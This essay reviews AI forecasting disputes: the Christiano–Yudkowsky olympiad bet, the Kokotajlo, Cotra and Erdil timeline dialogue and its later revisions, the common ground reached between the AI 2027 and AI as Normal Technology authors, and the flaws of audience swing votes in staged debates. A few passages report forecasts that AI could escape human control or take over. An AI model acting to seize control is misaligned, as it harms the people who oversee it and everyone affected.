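Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one question to bet on: whether an AI would win a gold medal at one of the International Mathematical Olympiads (IMOs) from 2022 to 2025. The IMO is an annual contest in which school pupils have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to its time limits. In predictions published in February 2022, Christiano put the probability at 8 per cent. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano later treated as exactly 16. They staked no money, only what Christiano called "1 bit of epistemic credit".

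The terms of the bet were unclear. Yudkowsky had said the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, which might include a system built after that summer's contest. Traders on Manifold, a website where people trade predictions for play money, argued over whether a new model that solved the 2024 problems in early 2025 would settle the bet. Christiano replied in the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he would now judge only by the 2025 contest. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a separate bet on the same achievement, in which the two bettors had named someone to rule on such disputes.

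On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level under the contestants' rules, without tools or internet access (Willison 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Google DeepMind announced a gold two days later. The organisers had invited DeepMind but could not verify OpenAI's score, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI chatbots claim gold at International Math Olympiad*, so DeepMind's result was the safer basis for settling the bet. A DeepMind entry had reached silver in 2024, but Willison notes that it took up to three days on some problems. A reader noted under Christiano's post that the Manifold market resolved to Yes, with Christiano confirming.

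The same achievement did not meet the terms of every prediction. Struct's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025* lists another market on an AI gold medal, which paid Yes only if one of two named prize competitions showed that an AI had won. On that page, Yes traded at a tenth of a cent per dollar of payout. One of the competitions, the IMO Grand Challenge, required the AI to be open source, a condition Yudkowsky had rejected for his own prediction.

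Christiano had also given a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of these contests, which by his rule was usually the sixth. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that both companies' models failed on the sixth problem in 2025. This is consistent with Christiano's forecast, but Yudkowsky had given no figure for comparison.

### How little the gold medal settles

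The Bayes factor is 16 divided by 8, so the gold medal favours Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. A reader who had thought the two men equally likely to be right should now give Yudkowsky a two-in-three chance of being right, and one who had favoured Christiano by 4 to 1 should still favour him, but by 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1.

Even this probably overstates the evidence about takeoff. Before the result, one commenter objected that neither man had spent much effort on the olympiad question, and proposed a factor of 1.05 if Yudkowsky won. Christiano largely agreed, saying that the bet tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in and had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded areas. But he also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard, or sudden, takeoff from 30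 to 50 per cent. His odds would go from 3:7 to 1:1, which implies he thought the medal was about 2.3 times as likely if takeoff would be hard as if it would not.

Both men had also thought a gold medal unlikely, and some other people had given it a much better chance.

| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Bayes factor against Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 2.3% | 0.3 |
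| Christiano | 8% | 1 |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 8.6% | 1.1 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2 |
| A reader commenting on the bet | 30% | 3.8 |
| Manifold, early price | 40% | 5 |

The Manifold price came from a new market, and a trader had just pushed it down from 58 per cent because he thought it was too high. Even so, some people had done better than both Christiano and Yudkowsky, and an observer who used this event to choose between the two would overlook them.

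Luck also contributed to the result. Christiano had warned that an AI with several attempts might get an unusually easy set of problems. Epoch AI found that the 2025 set had five problems of easy or medium difficulty and one exceptionally hard problem. Solving the first five was just enough for gold, and only one other olympiad since 2000 had that many easy or medium problems.

The route to the medal arguably supports gradual progress more than sudden progress. In May 2025 a Google model had already solved a problem from the American olympiad that was harder than any of those five, and Epoch AI regards the July result mainly as a gain in reliability. Still, the advance was far larger than people had expected in 2021. In a statement reprinted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, Alexander Wei of OpenAI recalled predicting in 2021 that AI would score 30 per cent on the MATH benchmark by July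 2025, and thinking everyone else was too optimistic. Progress in mathematics was faster than Christiano expected, but it may still have been as smooth as his theory required. One reader commented under Christiano's post that by the time the debate reached this bet, they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

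## Two timeline disagreements followed from 2023 to 2026

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about the shape of AI progress and seldom gave dates. In two other disputes, the participants gave dates and returned to the subject after new evidence had come in, so we can see whose views changed and why. Daniel Kokotajlo took part in both. His opponent in the first was Ege Erdil, a forecaster then at the research group Epoch AI, and in the second Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University.

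### The dialogue of November 2023

In November 2023 Oliver Habryka invited Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra to a three-hour typed conversation about their forecasts. Kokotajlo then worked at OpenAI and Cotra at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. In *AI Timelines*, Habryka gives their median forecasts for when AI could replace 99 per cent of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Ord later compared these forecasts and found that they overlapped.

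Habryka began by asking each participant which of their beliefs the others would most disagree with. Kokotajlo and Cotra used the same kind of model. Both estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI and when companies would have that much, and both assumed that better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. They disagreed about the inputs. Kokotajlo's estimate of the computation required was a few powers of ten lower than Cotra's, partly because he thought an AI could learn long tasks mainly by training on short ones.

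Erdil doubted the model itself. He gave a 50 per cent chance that, thirty years later, it would seem to have captured all or most of what mattered. He would more or less agree with Cotra if the model was right, but if it was wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait. For example, if Cotra's distribution gives an 85 per cent chance of AGI within 40 years, and a wrong model would mean a 15 per cent chance, weighting the two equally gives 50 per cent at 40 years, which is Erdil's median. If he had put 80 per cent on the model, he would have reached 50 per cent when Cotra's distribution reached about 60 per cent, probably only a few years after her own median. So much of the gap between 13 and 40 years came from how far he trusted the model.

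Cotra replied that computing power deserved more weight, because almost everyone who had come close to predicting when AI would become interesting had relied on it. She thought the roboticist Hans Moravec's forecast looked particularly good. Erdil, who knew the forecast only second-hand, answered that Moravec had predicted in 1988 that AI would match the human brain by about 2010. If it did so in about 2037, Cotra's own median, it would have taken 49 years instead of 22. Cotra and Erdil were describing the same record but disagreed about whether a forecast that far off counts as a success.

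The three also forecast when humanity would use 1,000 times as much energy as it did then. Erdil distrusted arguments for such extreme conclusions because he could imagine a compelling story on either side and found it hard to judge how much weight to give each. Past growth partly supports his caution. Energy use had grown about tenfold in a century, and a thousandfold rise takes ten doublings, or nearly two hundred years at the fastest historical rate. Kokotajlo thought models or debates between people with different views were a better guide than suspicion of extreme conclusions. He did not know how to make progress on this, and they went back to the question about jobs.

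They made more progress on Hofstadter's law, the joke that things take longer than you expect even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Cotra thought Kokotajlo's forecast left little room for it, and Erdil thought the same of Cotra's. Erdil would correct for it by multiplying the expected wait. Kokotajlo replied that the law applies to people who imagine a series of steps and overlook the obstacles, but that people don't halve the slope of a trend in computing power because projects tend to run late. He had corrected for the law where he thought it applied. He could easily picture AGI in 2025, so he doubled the two-year wait and got 2027.

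All three were interested in one crux, transfer, which is the ability to apply what one has learned to something very different. People, for example, evolved to hunt on the savannah but can run companies. Erdil did not expect AI to generalise that well in the next few years, and Cotra leaned the same way, which surprised Habryka. This was one of Erdil's main reasons for thinking that AI would not soon replace people throughout the economy. Cotra thought companies could get around this limitation by training an AI directly for AI research, which it would then be good at in the way a grizzly bear is good at catching salmon. Another participant asked Erdil to imagine an AI, trained on other kinds of video game, that became decent at its first shooting game after about an hour of play. Erdil said that if he saw this in 2025, he would probably change his forecast substantially. According to the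 closing summary, which all three approved, his timeline would then be more like Cotra's.

Kokotajlo and Cotra also disagreed about what the next few years of spending would achieve. At the time, AI companies could quickly enlarge their training runs by paying more, but once a run cost tens of billions of dollars, further growth would depend on building more chip factories and data centres. Cotra gave about a 25 per cent chance that AI would be able to do the remote jobs before that point, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. Habryka noted that such a slowdown can make a disagreement look larger than it is, because any probability not assigned to the period of easy growth falls much later. A near-term difference of 25 points had become a nine-year difference between their medians. Cotra found such a small near-term difference hard to argue about, because evidence only three times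 as likely on one view as on the other would close it.

Kokotajlo believed that better algorithms could greatly advance AI even without more computing power, and that his team at OpenAI could work about ten times as fast if it had very quick AI engineers. Cotra thought tenfold was too much to expect from the first such systems. But Kokotajlo was reluctant to describe the improvements he had in mind, and he suggested that someone who did not work at OpenAI should sketch how a company might build AGI. The other two therefore could not examine part of his case. Similarly, readers of METR's report three years later could not see what Anthropic had redacted.

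Anyone could check some of the other claims. Erdil mentioned reports that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could not play tic-tac-toe, and said he had not checked them. Readers tested it and reported in the comments that GPT-4 could follow the rules but often missed winning moves. A theatre audience would have had to accept or reject the reports without testing them.

### The scenarios they wrote down

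Towards the end, Erdil described the world he expected under his median forecast. Companies would keep enlarging their training runs for five to ten years and then run into shortages. AI might win gold at the mathematical olympiad within five years, and in ten years a single AI company might earn about $30 billion a year. The industry would be valuable, as today's technology industry is, but would not transform the economy. Kokotajlo asked why the remaining engineering should take thirty years after 2030 rather than three or three hundred. Erdil answered that his median was based on intuition and expressed the odds at which he would bet. He gave a one in three chance that it would take more than 75 years and a one in five chance that it would take more than 175.

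Kokotajlo then wrote a scenario in six stages that ended with superintelligence in the third quarter of 2026. All three said what probability they would give to AGI by 2027 after seeing each stage.

| Stage and date in the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A better model than GPT-4 that can use a computer (early 2024) | 50% | 28% | 6% |
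| 2. The model becomes a popular general assistant (mid-2024) | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. A larger model plays some new games decently at first try (early 2025) | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Millions treat AI as a co-worker, and AI reportedly doubles researchers' productivity (mid-2025) | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. AI does basically all the AI research at one company (early 2026) | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Kokotajlo and Erdil would both have raised their forecasts over the first four stages, but the gap between them would have widened from 44 percentage points to 60. At the fifth stage, Erdil's forecast would have jumped from 30 to 95 per cent, which means he would treat that stage as about 44 times as likely if AGI was coming by 2027 as if it was not. For the other two, that ratio was only about 2.

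When another participant expressed surprise, it emerged that Erdil had taken "doing all the work by itself" to mean that the AI could run the whole company, which he already considered AGI. If it could automate only the research, he might raise his forecast slightly or not at all. He would then still be at about 30 per cent after AI had taken over AI research, while Kokotajlo would be at 95. This was the largest disagreement of the afternoon, and the participants might easily have mistaken it for agreement if nobody had asked about the number.

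None of the three announced a new median at the end. Kokotajlo admitted that Cotra was right about how slowly AI companies turn a promising method into a working system. He had assumed that at least one company would eagerly take the fastest route to AGI. But he thought this slowness would delay AGI by only a few years, while his main disagreement with Cotra was about how much training AGI needs.

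Habryka had also asked whether the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Kokotajlo had assumed that governments and companies would delay AI by a year at most, whereas Cotra had included regulation among many reasons progress might be slow. The question deserved more time than it got. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project was still unclear about the same assumption in the summer of 2026.

Kokotajlo later reported in the comments that he and Erdil had found a better test over dinner. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who does not write code, had many ideas for experiments on AI systems. He thought that within four years AI assistants would probably be able to replace the engineers he needed to run most of them. By Kokotajlo's account, Erdil thought this would probably not happen within fifteen years. Suppose Kokotajlo gave success within four years a 60 per cent chance and Erdil gave it 15 per cent.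 Success would then favour Kokotajlo by 4 to 1, and failure would favour Erdil by about 2 to 1. Either result would be much stronger evidence than any result of the olympiad bet. The four years end in late 2027. The test was meant to compare opinions rather than to be a wager, and Kokotajlo declined when a reader pressed him to stake money on his forecasts.

### What had moved by early 2025

Early in 2025 a reader returned to the dialogue and compared Erdil's scenario with what had happened since. OpenAI had earned $4 billion in 2024, and if the revenue of AI companies kept tripling each year, it would reach about $30 billion in 2026, seven years earlier than in the scenario. A gold medal at that summer's olympiad also looked likely. Erdil replied that progress had been faster than he expected in some respects, and he found the point about revenue particularly striking. He shortened his median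 estimate for the automation of remote jobs from 40 years to 30. He did not shorten it further because AI's ability to stay coherent and act independently over long tasks had improved only about as fast as he had predicted.

His revenue estimate has since proved even further off. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #190*, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $67 billion a year. That counts heavily against his schedule, but it doesn't refute his claim that AI would be valuable without transforming the economy, since an ordinary technology company can also grow very large.

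Cotra's forecast also became much earlier. After the dialogue she had funded new tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. She had expected the tests to last two or three years before AI mastered them, but they seemed likely to last only half as long. She now placed herself close to the reader who had checked Erdil's scenario. That reader's forecast was roughly the geometric mean of her old forecast of 13 years and Kokotajlo's of 4. This is about 7 years, which puts the date around 2031 or 2032, depending on whether the count starts in 2023 or 2025. Cotra said her forecast changed partly because she now relied heavily on engineers who worked with the newest systems, which she rarely used herself.

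Participants also disagreed about how to convert the models' test scores into human working time, though nobody disputed the scores themselves. Cotra wrote that agents could already complete programming tasks that would take experts several hours. Another commenter pointed to a government evaluation in which the models failed every attempt at almost all the cybersecurity tasks that had taken people more than 40 minutes. A third replied that those times came from the fastest professional teams and that a typical specialist would need much longer.

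One of Cotra's other predictions had failed in the opposite direction. She had expected an assistant that could book flights and restaurants before AI could do programming tasks of more than an hour, but no such assistant that she would use had appeared. She wrote that if it had arrived along with the faster benchmark results, her timelines would have matched Kokotajlo's. He gave its absence almost no weight, because he thought useful assistants did not need to appear until a year or two before superintelligence. They had found a disagreement about what kind of evidence matters, which is the purpose of a search for cruxes. It was clearer after fourteen months of events than it had been after three hours of discussion.

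Kokotajlo kept 2027 as his median for AGI. During 2024, agents had improved faster than he expected and large new models had appeared more slowly. He also said that he and others had repeated the scenario exercise several times. Participants told them that having to write out a median scenario was more valuable than the discussion, so later sessions consisted mostly of writing.

### Erdil's other exchanges in 2025

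Erdil next debated Matthew Barnett, a colleague at Epoch AI whose forecast was less extreme than Kokotajlo's, for about four hours in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* (2025) puts Barnett's forecast for AI that drives substantial economic growth at 10 to 15 years and Erdil's at 30 to 35 years or more. The summary is machine-written, and the person who posted it had not listened to the recording, so the figures are only a rough guide. It traces the dispute to whether the ability to act independently is a much harder problem than specialised intelligence, which is close to the reason Erdil had just given for not shortening his timeline further. If the figures are right, his forecast had not changed since his comment under the 2023 dialogue.

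He made a similar prediction on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025, alongside Tamay Besiroglu, with whom he had run Epoch AI. The first chapter of the episode, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, is about AGI taking another three decades, but the episode description gives the pair "2045+ timelines". The two figures are compatible only if 2045 is a lower limit. Both guests thought an intelligence explosion implausible, but despite their long timelines they expected large economic effects, with the economy eventually doubling every year or two.

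Erdil and Besiroglu were launching Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and Patel disclosed that he had invested in it. The investment is no reason to think he misreported their views, but a moderator who has invested in a guest's company is poorly placed to challenge that guest. Kokotajlo also had an interest by then, because he headed an organisation known for predicting early dates.

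### Kokotajlo and Erdil in November 2026

Patel brought the two men together for an episode published on 27 November 2026. He writes in the notes to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that he had expected a debate, but that they agreed on much more than he had thought. Their main disagreement was whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel reports that Erdil put the probability at about 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at more than 50.

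In the conversation, Erdil gave a range of 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years, so the notes give the top of his range and a deadline almost a year earlier than his. He was also talking about a particular mechanism, often called a software-only singularity, in which computing power and, roughly, the supply of real-world data stay fixed. Better AI uses those resources more efficiently to do AI research, which produces still better AI, and the loop continues through many orders of magnitude before it fades. Ten years of progress might then take six months. Erdil did not think the evidence justified high confidence in this scenario.

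Kokotajlo said it was slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. He thought progress would then probably speed up a great deal, and that AI's current weaknesses, such as its need for huge amounts of data, would soon disappear. In the notes, this becomes an expectation of superintelligence next year. Patel had also introduced him as believing that AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying he did not think everyone would probably be dead in a couple of years, but did think people would probably lose control of AI unless companies slowed down substantially.

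The forecasts in this dispute cover several different events.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Kokotajlo | AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs | Median 2027 |
| November 2023 | Cotra | The same | Median about 2037 |
| November 2023 | Erdil | The same | Median about 2063 |
| Early 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | Median 2027 |
| Early 2025 | Erdil | Complete automation of remote jobs | Median about 2055 |
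| 2025 | Erdil and Besiroglu | AGI | 2045 or later |
| November 2026 | Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| November 2026 | Erdil | Software-only singularity within three years | 10–20% |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | The same | Over 50% |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | AI fully automates AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |

Erdil's median moved about 23 years earlier over three years. The real change may be larger, because full automation, if it includes physical work, is a harder target than the remote jobs he was forecasting in 2023. Kokotajlo's forecast ended close to where it started, but it changed in between. Before his revision in early 2026, he did not expect even the Automated Coder, an easier milestone than AGI, until late 2029.

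Events seem to have prompted most of their revisions. Erdil credited faster progress, and above all revenue, for his first. Kokotajlo's group made its latest after the METR report. The record does not show either man abandoning a position because the other had refuted it in conversation. Mowshowitz thought that many people should have updated without the METR report. He argued in November that the new forecasts mostly corrected this earlier failure, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own pace for months. If he is right, the important event was a trusted outsider's confirmation of a claim that people had heard and discounted.

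The arguments still had some effect on how Erdil used the evidence. He noticed the revenue figures because he had written down a number in 2023 and a reader later checked it. Without the scenario, the reader would have had nothing to compare with OpenAI's accounts, and a forecaster with a median of 40 years could have seen the industry have another good year without commenting on it.

The six-stage scenario was a less successful test. Kokotajlo has since judged that the world roughly reached the fourth stage, some months late. Erdil's 2023 answers implied that, once that stage was reached, he would give AGI by 2027 a 30 per cent chance. His later estimate is only 10 to 20 per cent by 2029, but it refers to a more demanding event, and he might dispute that the fourth stage had arrived. One participant had warned at the time that the stages were too vague for anyone to decide whether they had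 happened. Attaching a measurement to each stage would have taken little effort.

Erdil and Kokotajlo still had the disagreement that Erdil's misreading of the fifth stage had exposed in 2023. Erdil told Patel that belief in a software-only singularity was the main thing separating them, and that it also separated him from Paul Christiano, Patel's previous guest. Christiano had defended gradual progress against Yudkowsky, but according to Mowshowitz he now predicted very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

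The evidence on the video-game demonstration discussed in 2023 is incomplete. He had said that his timeline would move closer to Cotra's if an AI learned one unfamiliar kind of game within an hour. He later told Patel that by the end of 2027 he expected AI able to beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots able to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Beating every game on Steam sounds more demanding than learning one in an hour, but an AI might do it after millions of practice rounds, which would be little evidence of transfer. Kokotajlo could fairly ask him how much practice he has in mind. His median of 2040 for full automation is already near the 2037 that Cotra gave for remote jobs in 2023, so he may have moved before seeing any such demonstration.

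By Patel's account, both men also thought the difference between their probabilities was not very important for policy. They thought either figure was high enough to require a serious plan, and that antagonising China was unwise if a global treaty on superintelligence might become necessary. They disagreed about whether to pause AI development at that point, which Erdil thought premature, and about how AI would treat people once it was far more capable than they were.

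### Kokotajlo and Narayanan

In the second dispute, one opponent, Narayanan, mostly declines to reason from the date of AGI. In April 2025 he and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they expected AI to bring gradual, year-on-year growth, as earlier inventions had. Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2027* the same month. In that scenario, as summarised in Astral Codex Ten's post *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents begin to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, AI passes human level in the middle of that year, and it reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The post's subtitle adds "Or maybe 2028", and the dates describe one scenario, not a median forecast.

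Kokotajlo had earned some credibility with a forecast he wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, about the next five years of AI. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten found it broadly right up to 2025. Kokotajlo had expected American limits on chip exports to China in 2024 and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-written propaganda that did not appear. Alexander had helped write *AI 2027*, and another reviewer might have been more critical of the forecast.

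Narayanan and Kokotajlo debated in June 2025 on the Limitless Podcast, whose two hosts moderated. Judging by the published chapter list, little of the debate concerned dates. About 25 of its 71 minutes were on whether AI is a normal technology, and about 20 more were on power and whether the risks are manageable. The hosts gave about eight minutes to AGI as a milestone and less than twelve to what AI will be like by 2030.

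Kokotajlo had also debated Kapoor, as had Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. The group then replied in writing with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which traces the biggest disagreement to the group's expectation that AI would start improving itself in a loop some time in the next 2 to 10 years. The group thought the resulting systems would make Narayanan and Kapoor's estimates of what AI cannot do irrelevant. It wrote that its strongest answer was therefore its entire body of work, but that much material is hard to present in an hour-long debate. Nothing in 2026 could have refuted the forecast either, since the period runs from 2027 to 2035.

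Narayanan and Kapoor had described a similar obstacle in a guide to their essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They explained why a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find and why people committed to one worldview have difficulty understanding another. Averaging two dates makes sense only if both sides think the date matters in the same way. Kokotajlo expects most of the important consequences to follow soon after AI can do AI research, while Narayanan thinks they depend on how institutions and workers adopt what the laboratories produce.

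### The statement of common ground

On 12 November 2025 the two camps published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which set out the points they all agreed on. The other three signatories were Kokotajlo, Lifland and another author of *AI 2027*.

They agreed that AI works mostly as an ordinary tool until strong AGI appears, if it ever does. They also agreed on several nearer-term predictions, according to an abstract of the article by Kapoor and colleagues. Existing benchmarks would probably become too easy by 2028, but high scores on them would not mean that AI could automate the corresponding work. Until at least 2029, AI would keep failing at some routine tasks and remain unsuitable where errors are unacceptable. Their policy priorities also overlapped a good deal.

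The two sides still disagreed about how fast AI would change the world, and Asterisk's edition of *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* opens with that disagreement. Kokotajlo's side expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade, with progress accelerating sharply around the time that AI automates AI research, while Narayanan's side expected no such acceleration.

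The predictions about benchmarks and routine failures are easy to check, but both sides made them, so checking them cannot show which side is right. The Forecasting Research Institute had the same problem with short-range events on which its experts and superforecasters agreed. If AI systems beat the benchmarks by 2028 while office work changes slowly, both Narayanan and Kokotajlo will have been right.

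Events in 2026 fit the prediction about scores so far. In October, Google and Meta released models with excellent benchmark results, but Mowshowitz thought it was too early to know whether either was really good, and he described Meta's presentation of its scores as suspicious. In the same week's news, a group had used ChatGPT to build a complete attack on the Chrome browser, and AI agents had rates of continued use that he called okay but not great. The signatories expected roughly this mix of impressive narrow feats and mediocre everyday usefulness.

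The prediction about routine failures is in more doubt because of a later forecast, not because of anything AI has done so far. The November 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues gives AI a roughly even chance of surpassing top experts before 2028, and an AI that capable would be unlikely to keep failing at routine work until 2029. Lifland signed the joint article a year earlier, and he now considers the prediction about as likely to fail as to succeed, unless it assumes that strong AGI has not arrived. The signatories probably did intend that condition. But it makes their agreement narrower than it looks, because the two sides can agree on what the years before AGI will be like while disagreeing completely about how many there will be.

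Narayanan made the condition explicit in July 2026, in a lecture at a large machine-learning conference in Seoul. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that his framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example because AI improves itself. He said people should take this possibility seriously, and that AI's abilities in software engineering and AI research were advancing very rapidly. He and Kokotajlo therefore disagree less about the pace of progress inside the laboratories than the titles of their essays suggest.

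The exception covers almost exactly the event that Kokotajlo predicts. If AI research becomes fully automatic in 2027 and progress explodes, Narayanan can say that his framework no longer applies. If that doesn't happen, Kokotajlo can point to the years remaining in his forecast. For the outcome to test their views, Narayanan would need to put a probability on the discontinuity, and both would need to say how large an acceleration qualifies. Without that threshold, the same evidence can fit both views. When METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at twice its historical rate, Kokotajlo's group treated the estimate as a reason to expect the loop to start within about a year. Someone on Narayanan's side could call the same doubling a large but ordinary productivity gain.

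Narayanan made a second claim in Seoul that is easier to test. He said that no laboratory milestone a company could reach would suddenly put everyone out of work, and that jobs would change radically but through a long process of adaptation. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2027 can agree with that, because people's views on the claim depend on how fast they expect AI to spread through the economy, rather than on when they expect AGI. Testing it would require agreeing on a laboratory milestone, such as one company automating its AI research, and counting the jobs lost one and five years later.

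## Staged debates and audience votes

Kokotajlo and Narayanan argued on a podcast, and nobody declared a winner. Many organisers of live debates ask the audience to pick one, and they usually measure the audience swing, which is the change in the vote from start to end. The swing gives a clear result the same evening, but it depends on who came, how the organisers worded the motion and which side started out more popular, as well as on the arguments.

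### How a swing vote works

At Intelligence Squared US (now Open to Debate), a New York debate series, audience members can vote for the motion, against it, or undecided, both before and after the debate. Its moderator, John Donvan, told Slate (2015) that the winner is the side whose share of the vote has changed most, in percentage points.

In January 2014 two teams debated the motion "Obamacare is now beyond rescue". The radio station WAER (2014) gave the votes, from which the changes and the last undecided figure follow:

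| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 16% | 32% | +16 |
| Against | 53% | 59% | +6 |
| Undecided | 31% | 9% | −22 |

The motion lost the vote 59 to 32, but its support had doubled during the debate, so it won by ten points on swing, the change in each side's share of the vote. The motion was close to a prediction, and the law was still in force ten years later, so the side that won on swing seems to have had the worse forecast.

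Counting only the final vote would be no fairer. *Winning a Debate*, an analysis of 88 Intelligence Squared debates, found that the side that was more popular beforehand usually remained so afterwards, so the final vote mostly reflects what the audience already thought.

### Why the swing can mislead

The people who attend a debate are seldom typical of the public. In *Resolved* (2014), Megan McArdle described arguing that Obamacare was beyond rescue on Manhattan's Upper West Side, about the least friendly place she could imagine for that motion. She also thought the wording was a handicap, since her opponents only had to show that the law might not be completely beyond rescue. But an unfriendly audience can help under swing scoring because it leaves more people to win over, in McArdle's case the 84 per cent who were not already on her side.

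Suppose 70 per cent of an audience expects AGI by 2035, 30 per cent does not, and each speaker converts one in ten of the other's supporters. Of every hundred people, seven leave the majority and three join it. The majority falls to 66 per cent, so its side loses a debate scored by the change in votes, even though the speakers were equally persuasive.

Real votes show a similar pattern. In *Why Refuse To Debate*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson recorded the results of 27 debates and found that the side with less initial support almost always gained. In the 88 debates covered by *Winning a Debate*, teams supporting the motion lost six of the seven debates in which they began with at least 60 per cent of the vote. Seven debates is a very small sample, and teams opposing the motion showed no such trend when they began far ahead.

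The same analysis identifies six debates in which the official losers had persuaded a larger proportion both of the undecided and of the other side's supporters. One was a 2018 debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous. The side arguing that they are began with 57 per cent of the audience, and the other side with 25 per cent. It converted 44 per cent of its opponents and lost 26 per cent of its own supporters to them. In an audience of 100, that means gaining 11 people and losing 15. Its share fell by a point, the other side's rose by ten, and the other side won. Scoring by the proportion converted would not solve the problem, because sides that start with a majority nearly always win under that method.

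The economist Bryan Caplan criticised the rule after winning under it. In Bet On It's *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results*, he points out that someone who defends a position with no initial support cannot lose. In a debate about timelines, the rule would favour whichever date the audience found less plausible at the start.

Undecided voters often determine the result. Open to Debate's *Thoughts From The Lectern* describes another debate in which 8 per cent of the audience switched from supporting the motion to opposing it and 8 per cent switched the other way. The undecided share fell from 28 to 6 per cent, and the side that won over most of those voters won the debate.

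Some people who first vote "undecided" may already have an opinion. In Marginal Revolution's *Debating Economics* (2009), Alex Tabarrok doubted that 30 per cent of an audience could be truly undecided about whether it is wrong to pay for sex, and that most of them would then make up their minds that night. He suspected that they had misreported their first vote. Such misreporting is less likely in a debate about AGI, since many people have never thought about when it will arrive. Tabarrok also argued that if the teams are evenly matched on average, new information should move an audience towards the minority view about as often as away from it. If the first vote predicts which way the audience will move, good arguments therefore cannot explain the whole shift.

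People can also misreport their views deliberately. If five supporters of a motion in a hall of 100 vote against it at first and for it at the end, they add ten points to its margin without changing their minds. In *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*, Gene Epstein describes a case at the Soho Forum, the debate series he directs. Before one debate, a Substack post from the negative side urged readers to use this tactic. The negative side won by 2.43 points. Epstein found no evidence that the post had affected the result, but he labelled the result "open to question". He treats any margin below 5 points as a dead heat, and 14 of the forum's first 60 debates were that close.

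The Soho Forum counts only people who vote both before and after a debate. Without that rule, people who leave early can look like people who have changed their minds. When Hanson debated Yudkowsky in person in 2011, he went from five votes behind to one ahead, by one reader's tally, but 20 fewer people took a side in the second vote.

Even honest voters may interpret the motion differently the second time. After losing a debate on the motion "Let Anyone Take a Job Anywhere", Caplan argued on Econlib (2013) that many people had first voted for it because they broadly favoured immigration, and that the debate then taught them to take the words literally. He admitted that this explanation was self-serving, and his main evidence was that it described his own teammate. But the same could easily happen with a motion such as "AGI is coming soon". Someone might vote for it because AI is improving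 quickly, then vote against it after learning that AGI must do every job, without changing their forecast.

### Who wins, and why

In *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US*, the political scientist Lee Drutman (2016) looked at 119 debates. He left out undecided voters and measured each side's share of the rest. On average, the winner gained 10.3 points. The median gain was 15.3 points for science and technology and 7.6 for politics, perhaps because audiences know less about science and get fewer cues about it from their political party. A 15-point swing in a debate about AI timelines would therefore be ordinary.

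Winners also seem to engage more with their opponents. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, tracked which words each side introduced and which it took up from the other in 108 of these debates. Winning teams took up more of the points their opponents had raised during the discussion, usually to challenge them. A model based on such patterns picked the winner up to 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Audiences therefore appear to reward rebuttal, which is one advantage a debate has over a lecture.

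The content of the arguments matters too. In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) built a model that predicted the winners of 118 debates from the speakers' style and the topics they raised. It was right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent when it used style alone. People who did not know the results rated 44 per cent of the winners' topics as strong, and 30 per cent of the losers'.

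This is encouraging, but a "strong" topic here means one that persuades people. In a death penalty debate, the execution of innocent people is a strong topic for abolitionists however they present it. A story about an AI failing at a simple task might work just as well for an AGI sceptic, yet provide very little evidence about when AGI will arrive. The researchers also couldn't check whether the winners were right, because most of the motions were about what someone ought to do.

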